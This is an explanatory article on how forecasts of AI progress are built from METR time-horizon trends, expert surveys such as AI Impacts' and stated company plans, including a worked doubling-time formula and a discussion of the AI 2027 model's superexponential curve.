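# How forecasts of AI progress combine trend extrapolation, expert elicitation and stated plans

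## What kinds of evidence go into a forecast of AI progress?

A forecast of AI progress estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a stated year. Governments, investors and AI companies use such forecasts to decide what to fund, build or regulate. Forecasters use three kinds of evidence: measurements of past progress, the judgement of people who know the field, and what AI developers say they intend to do. They often combine the results into a single date or probability. That figure may summarize the uncertainty well, or it may hide a disagreement about how AI progress works, and a reader who sees only the figure cannot tell which.

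Three sources from 2026 give dates ranging from 2027 to 2050 for different AI milestones. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which publishes a mathematical model of AI progress. In September, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring a standing panel of AI experts gave 2050 as its median year for artificial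 general intelligence (AGI). The panel's AGI is a system on sale to customers that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

A newspaper could run any of these as the date when AI catches up with people. They are 23 years apart.

### A record, a belief and an intention

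The 2027 date comes mostly from trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it forward. One widely used series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks each new model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled human would need. At the 80% success rate, the longest time horizon was about an hour and a half in April 2026 and just over three hours in May, after METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. These figures describe past progress, and any projection beyond them assumes that whatever has driven the trend so far will keep driving it in the same way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper, reports extrapolations in which AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and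 rightly calls them tentative.

The 2050 date comes from expert elicitation, which means asking people with relevant knowledge for dates or probabilities using a fixed procedure. An elicited number is direct evidence of what the person who gave it believes. It is evidence about AI only to the extent that the person knows something about AI's future, which is hard to judge because nobody has a record of correct predictions about AGI. But people can consider factors that no data series includes, such as a coming shortage of electricity or a change of government.

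OpenAI's March 2028 target is a stated plan, and plans are unusual evidence because they help to bring about what they describe. A company that announces a target, hires for it and pays for the data centres makes the target more likely to be met, though not certain. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the report's experts see the industry's "unprecedented" investment commitments as a sign that developers expect further gains, but say that limits on energy, data or chip production could still slow them. A target also comes with no probability. When the heads of AI companies say that AGI is two to five years away, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* records, they are stating a belief, which belongs with the elicited judgements even though no one followed a fixed procedure to obtain it.

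The three kinds of evidence influence one another. The panel that gave 2050 for AGI also forecast METR's time horizons, so its members had METR's trend in front of them. An extrapolated curve can also rest largely on opinion. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) named coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programming, as their favourite series to extrapolate. Much of the evidence for that series comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much faster AI made them. Their estimate was 1.25 times at first and four times about seven months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought four was too high and used two instead. For the speed of growth, he partly deferred to the impressions of two other researchers.

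Developers also supply a lot of the data. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave the most weight to a METR report with an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the gain. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the report, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Another of the November extrapolations starts from a chart Anthropic published of how much of its research work AI does at each level of autonomy.

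*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argues that agreement across independent methods strengthens the evidence. But these methods are not independent. Survey respondents, market traders and modellers read the same benchmark results and company announcements, often in the same week, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

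### Dates as probabilities

Nearly all serious forecasters hold a probability distribution over dates rather than a single date, giving more probability to the years when they think arrival is more likely. They usually report this distribution as percentiles. The 25th percentile is the year by which the forecaster sees a 25% chance that the event has happened, and the median, or 50th percentile, is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The panel's experts put the 25th percentile for AGI at 2039 and the 75th at 2065. The median of 2050 alone leaves out the more useful information that the typical expert allowed a one-in-four chance of AGI at least eleven years earlier.

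Even those percentiles come with a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. The dates are conditional forecasts: they apply only if that agreement comes about. Taking the condition off is a matter of multiplication:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, given AGI before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

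By the same calculation, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065. (The arithmetic is rough, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.) The 2027 forecast is also conditional. It assumes no deliberate slowdown, and dropping that assumption would move the forecast later too.

A forecast's median is different from its single most likely year. If a forecaster thinks an event will probably come soon but might take half a century, the most likely year is well before the median. Much of the confusion over *AI 2027* came from this difference. Kokotajlo and others published it in April 2025 as a scenario, a coherent account of one possible future, in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge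 lumea în curând*, a Romanian report drawing on The Guardian, the team had offered 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous programming, while some members had later dates in mind. Kokotajlo has since said that the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. Those estimates don't contradict the scenario, because a scenario has to give one year for each event. Adding detail to a scenario also makes it less likely that every part will come true.

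The AI 2027 scenario can still be used to measure the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. By stretching the scenario's timeline to match the 65% pace, they produced a forecast in which the progression from automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027.

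Forecasters also differ in where they start. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case itself, such as how many researchers there are, how much computing power they have and how much of the work AI can do. Taking the outside view means asking how similar cases turned out. Most people mix the two, and when they adjust a model's output by judgement, forecasters call the result an all-things-considered forecast. For example, the AI Futures Project's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Eli Lifland moved his own median to 2030 because he reasoned that models of this sort tend to contain unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more right, and he moved the new model's dates later for the same reason, though by less. Three months later, he and his co-authors expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, earlier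 than both the 2028 and 2030 dates for the coder. The outside view had given him reason to think his model was probably wrong somewhere, but no way to know whether its dates were too early or too late.

### Fixing the target

These comparisons mean little unless it is clear what each forecast predicts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasts often treat as one. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is deployed when firms have built it into widely used products and workflows. Societal change comes when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security are large enough to measure. The gaps between stages can be long. US factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gaps can also be short, because software spreads over existing networks. ChatGPT had 100 million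 users within two months. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the societal change, so a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major effect on jobs until 2045" can both be right.

The milestones in common use sit at different points along this line. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is far broader, since it isn't limited to software engineering at AI companies. The research project AI Impacts uses the term for unaided machines that can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Its latest survey appears in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts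 tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*), which places HLMI firmly at the capability stage. The median answer in the latest survey was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), but the same researchers gave a date 56 years later when asked about automating all occupations.

AGI has no settled meaning. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part test for it. 80,000 Hours considers this test too strict because it includes general robotics, but also too lax because a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

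| Milestone | Stage | Date given | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Capability, inside one company | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Capability, inside one company | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AGI, Metaculus test | Capability | 2033 (median) | February 2026 |
| HLMI | Capability, adoption ignored | 2042 (median) | December 2024 |
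| AGI, expert panel's test | Capability, commercial release and the panel's agreement | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | April–May 2026 |

The last column shows why the Superhuman AI Researcher has the earlier date even though it is the harder milestone. METR's report on Anthropic came out between the two forecasts.

### Disagreeing about words, numbers and causes

Some disputes about timing are only about definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Those researchers could agree with the panel that forecast 2050 on all the facts and differ only in what they call AGI, so averaging the two answers would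 not give the date of any particular event.

Differences in definition do not explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050. In the same November update, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. That milestone is close to the panel's definition of AGI, but the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's definition also requires commercial release and general agreement, which might add a few years. The panel answered before METR's report appeared, but this new evidence accounts for only a little of the gap, because Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was already earlier than 2029 in August. The allowance for a deliberate slowdown could explain more, though nobody has said how much, and the rest is disagreement about AI itself.

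Forecasters can disagree about estimates. The members of the AI Futures Project share a model but enter different values into it. In August, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 using Brendan Halstead's values. Halstead found this too confident and lowered it to 60%. Forecasters who share a model but enter different values agree about which measurements would settle the disagreement, and they should converge as the data come in.

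Structural disagreement is about which causes drive progress, and more data may not reduce it. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, and contrast this view with one of AI as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity. The modeller would see METR's finding about Anthropic as evidence that the feedback loop has started. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view could accept the same finding and still expect slow change, reasoning that faster research inside one company does not make hospitals or law firms reorganise any sooner.

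Estimates and structure are not always easy to separate. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether METR's time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and the AI Futures Project warns that the answer changes the predicted dates enormously. The measurements so far fit more than one curve shape, so forecasters choose between shapes based on their theories of what is driving the growth.

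According to the International AI Safety Report, AI progress through 2030 could plausibly plateau near present levels, slow down, hold steady or accelerate dramatically. A forecaster who takes both the plateau and the acceleration seriously has a distribution with two peaks, one in the next few years and one much later. The median can fall between them, in a year that the forecaster considers one of the least likely.

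## How does a trend become a date, and how much judgement does that take?

To turn METR's time horizons into a date, a forecaster needs three numbers: the current time horizon, its doubling time, and the time horizon an AI would need for the milestone. METR measures the first two. The forecaster has to supply the third, decide which measurements to use, and judge whether the doubling time will stay constant. These decisions can move the date by years.

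### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

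The researchers had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks without a human time, they made their own estimates. Next they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and scored each run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers could fit a curve for each model:

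P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

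Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' announcement dates and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on that scale means the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, and the 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days.

A three-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI with this horizon may still fail at some tasks that a person can do in three hours. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and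 had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the problem. When Kwa and colleagues tested tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

### The latest trend and its limits

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurements, with 228 tasks. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. But for models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. METR was mostly retesting the same models, so the faster trend came largely from the change of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For models released since 2024, the doubling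 time was 89 days.

The data are weakest for the longest tasks, where forecasters need them most. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the limit of its ability. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits its trend without the models above 16 hours and extends it to a work-year of 2,000 hours, which is 125 times that limit.

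In a January note for METR (2026), one of the method's main developers complained that many people overstate its precision. The note put growth over the previous nine months at about sixfold, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's next update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains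 Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### The date formula

If the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, the wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each one takes:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required time horizon ÷ present time horizon)

Suppose that a milestone requires an 80% time horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and that the present horizon is three hours. The horizon must then grow about 667-fold, which is about 9.4 doublings. That takes about 38 months if each doubling takes four months, and about 52 months if each takes five and a half.

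This example counts from April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos preview. METR published the model's three-hour figure in May, but it dates each model from its announcement. The table applies the formula to several doubling times that METR or the AI Futures Project has used. METR's doubling times are for the 50% time horizon, but the 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate.

| Doubling time | Origin | Months to one work-year | Date |
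|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 61 | Spring 2031 |
| 5.5 months | AI Futures Project, before April 2026 | 52 | Summer 2030 |
| 4.3 months | METR's trend since 2023 | 40 | August 2029 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 38 | Mid-2029 |
| 2.9 months | METR's trend since 2024 | 27 | July 2028 |

All three METR rows use the same measurements. They differ only in the year the fit begins, which moves the date by almost three years.

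Errors in the time horizon matter much less, because the formula takes its logarithm. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and a 10% change would move the date by about four months.

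The date depends on which years the fit includes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, shows the risk of going back too far. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Only a month after making forecasts for the year, the forecaster thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

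A trend line that starts too late may project a temporary pace into the future. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. If the 3.6-month figure is right, the slowdown had not begun by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the faster pace to the first reasoning models in 2024, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

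Some of the acceleration may come from the measuring scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models covered most of this easy range between GPT-4 (March 2023, about 4 minutes) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024, about 40 minutes). A trend line that includes those models could overstate how fast time horizons will grow in the harder range. But this effect can't explain the rapid growth since o1, which took place well above 30 minutes.

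A forecaster can also choose a different series, such as coding uplift, AI companies' revenue or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's version of that index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the two rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate. This agreement doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested.

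### The curve in AI 2027

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but the original timelines model behind the AI 2027 scenario also allowed for doublings that get shorter. The 2025 model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning roughly an AI that could take over an AI company's programming. One of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. Eli Lifland set the required time horizon at ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. Each gave about a 40% chance to exponential growth and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

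Later that year a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal published a long critique of the model. The main target was the second curve. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, which is a geometric series with a finite sum:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start and however long a time horizon the milestone requires. The evidence about present ability therefore hardly affects the answer. With exponential growth, going from Jurkovic's requirement to Lifland's adds more than two years to the wait. With the superexponential curve it adds about eight months. A Reddit user tested the point by running the project's code with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most common arrival date was still the middle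 of 2026. (The simulated dates come earlier than the bare curve implies because the code also assumes that AI will speed up AI research along the way.)

titotal also objected that the model treated the 10% as a known constant, though it affected the result more than almost anything else, and that the reasons for it were thin. One reason was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if delays have shrunk, progress in the underlying technology has been slower than release dates make it look, so the argument points the other way. Another was that someone who can do a one-month task needs few new skills for a two-month task. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer of them for long projects.

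Lifland read the critique before publication, agreed to drop the argument about release delays, and gave the 10% a range of values in a later version. He did not accept the broader objections to the method. The fullest defence of the curve is in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the successor to the original model. It argues that AI will at some point outperform people on tasks of every length. The time horizon will then be infinite, so the trend has to bend upwards before that.

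This is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually be superexponential, but not that the bend starts now or that 10% is the right size. The measurements don't settle this either. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity in finite time. Later models have come in above the old line, which could mean a bend or just a steeper straight line. Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*: nobody has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of AI ability, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. Human working time is a convenient unit, but a different unit could change the shape of the curve.

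The new model lets users pick an exponential curve or an even slower one. Its median dates for fully automated coding were three to five years later than the old model's, mainly because the team had changed how it models AI's contribution to AI research. The team said these changes shifted its views more than the new data did. That supports titotal's general complaint that the model's structure was driving the result, though a different assumption mattered most in the revision.

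### Why Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, after METR's version 1.1 and results from new models. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

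Starting from a time horizon of three hours, the formula gives a wait of about 60 months with Kokotajlo's old settings and about 38 with his new ones. The shorter doubling time accounts for roughly 14 of the 22 months' difference. The lower requirement accounts for the other eight, or about six if calculated at the new, faster rate. The change in doubling time is based on measurements, while the change in the requirement is based on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. No experiment can yet show what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, because no Automated Coder exists, and the project itself describes this step as a guess.

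But 38 months from April 2026 is mid-2029, a year later than his median. The gap is larger still because the April update came before METR's Mythos result, when the longest 80% time horizon was about an hour and a half. Starting from that horizon adds another doubling and moves the formula's date to autumn 2029. The median is earlier because the project's model doesn't use the plain formula. It assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and it usually makes later doublings easier than earlier ones. It also allows for slower growth in computing power, investment and staff, which pushes the date back, but in Kokotajlo's version the accelerating effects are stronger. Even if each doubling took only 10% less time than the one before, the 38 months would shrink to 25, ending in May 2028.

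METR's November study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that such an acceleration has begun. It put the speed-up since October 2025 at 1.9 times on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports. METR thought AI was the cause, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR also acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

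Forecasters then use judgement to adjust the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly as his usual allowance for unknown mistakes and partly because he thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo felt that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly relied on the model, which gave a later date than his intuition did. In April 2026 their medians were still two years apart, although both men were using the same equations and the same METR data.

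### Real work inside AI companies

All these calculations assume that METR's tasks are a fair guide to the work an automated coder or researcher would have to do, which Ramez Naam disputed in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their AI agents complete real research tasks of different lengths. From these data, Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. The 80% time horizons he infers on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

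OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), allows a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Two success rates are enough to fit METR's curve for each month, taking the middle of each range as the task length:

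| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. It still supports Naam, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete reliably has barely grown. The 50% row supports the forecasters, because its doubling time is only slightly longer than METR's. Both results can be true because success now depends less on a task's length than it did in March.

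Success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. When agents do some kinds of work well and others badly at almost any task length, the average success rate can pass 50% long before it reaches 80%.

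The best reply to Naam begins with a difference in how task lengths are measured. METR times contractors who have never seen the code, while OpenAI's estimates concern research work that its own staff know well. The 5-to-18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found could account for a large part of a 33-fold gap. Forecasters can also allow for the gap when they set the required time horizon. They require a work-year (2,000 hours) on METR's tasks, though few programming jobs take that long, partly because METR's tasks are easier than real ones. Someone who lowers the present time horizon to match OpenAI's data but leaves the requirement at 2,000 hours therefore counts the same gap twice.

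That reply works only if the gap is stable. A constant 33-fold gap delays the date by five doublings, or about 20 months at the four-month rate, however far away the milestone is. If the gap is growing, the delay is longer for more distant milestones. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work of the same length, OpenAI's figures understate the progress and some of the widening that Naam sees is not real, though nobody outside the company can check how much.

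Naam's evidence is strong against reading METR's chart as a description of what AI can do at work. It is weaker against the forecast dates, but it still counts, because an Automated Coder has to write the serving code as well as watch the training runs. Ten more doublings would take about four years at the 50% row's pace and nearly sixteen at the 80% row's pace.

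## What do expert surveys and forecasting panels measure?

Anyone who extrapolates a trend has to judge how long it will last and how far it has to go. Expert elicitation collects such judgements directly, often from hundreds or thousands of people. The resulting date depends on who answers, how analysts combine the answers into one number, and how the question is worded, which alone can shift the date by decades.

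### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. These were all the researchers in that group whose contact details it could find. About 15%, or 2,778 people, replied.

People with strong views about AI may be more likely to reply to a survey about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the precautions taken against this. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents so that people with no special interest in the subject would also take part. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have left because they disliked the questions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond. The respondents in this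 group expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The December 2024 survey had a lower response rate. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws names from. The results came out 21 months later, in September 2026, and the 2042 date for HLMI comes from people who had not yet seen GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 when they answered.

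### From three answers to one year

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three numbers rather than a full probability distribution. Half answer fixed-probability questions, estimating in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answer fixed-year questions, estimating the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The survey assigns people to the two groups at random, so the groups should hold the same beliefs on average.

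The 2023 method appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They treated each person's answers as three points on a graph of probability against time, and fitted a curve to them. The curve was a gamma distribution, which starts at zero, rises towards 100% and has two adjustable numbers that set its shape. They then averaged the heights of all the curves in each year:

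average probability by year t = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] ÷ N

Each respondent's curve gives the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have arrived by a given year. The headline date is the year in which the average of these curves reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, based on 1,714 respondents, that year was 2047, and the average reached 10% in 2027.

The survey's 2047 date, usually called its median, need not be the year a typical respondent had in mind. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2047 and the other half gave it a 10% chance, the average would still be 50%.

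The two ways of asking gave very different dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. The fixed-probability half, asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, gave a median of 20 years. The fixed-year half, asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. After curve-fitting and averaging, the 50% date was 17 years away (2040) for the fixed-probability half and 34 years away (2057) for the fixed-year half. The published date of 2047 combines the two halves' answers.

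That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, because both surveys mixed the two kinds of question, and even the half of the 2023 respondents with the later forecast gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Wording can have far larger effects than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues that asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. People who first saw example odds for other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers may be somewhat less affected because they have more practice with numbers.

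### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts also asks a separate random group about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI applies the same standard to tasks. In 2023, the two forecast dates were 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the dates should therefore nearly coincide.

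| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay if respondents considered adoption anyway. Some may have, but it is hard to see why they would do so for occupations and not for tasks.

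The questions also differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The full automation question comes at the end of a series, after respondents have said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and have then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date for all jobs than someone who has to imagine "every task" in the abstract. Grace and colleagues do not know how much of the gap this explains.

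Other answers in the 2023 survey fit badly with a gap of 69 years. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. If HLMI arrives in 2047, those 30 years end in 2077, almost four decades before the 50% date for the less demanding milestone of machines being able to do every job better and more cheaply than humans.

Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that respondents chose not to think about the question too hard. The survey results give this some support, since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Most of the others probably had no date in mind before the survey and based their answer on whatever came to mind when they read the question. They are experts on AI research, but predicting a date for HLMI also requires knowledge of economics, hardware and politics, as well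 as forecasting skill, which researchers have no particular reason to have.

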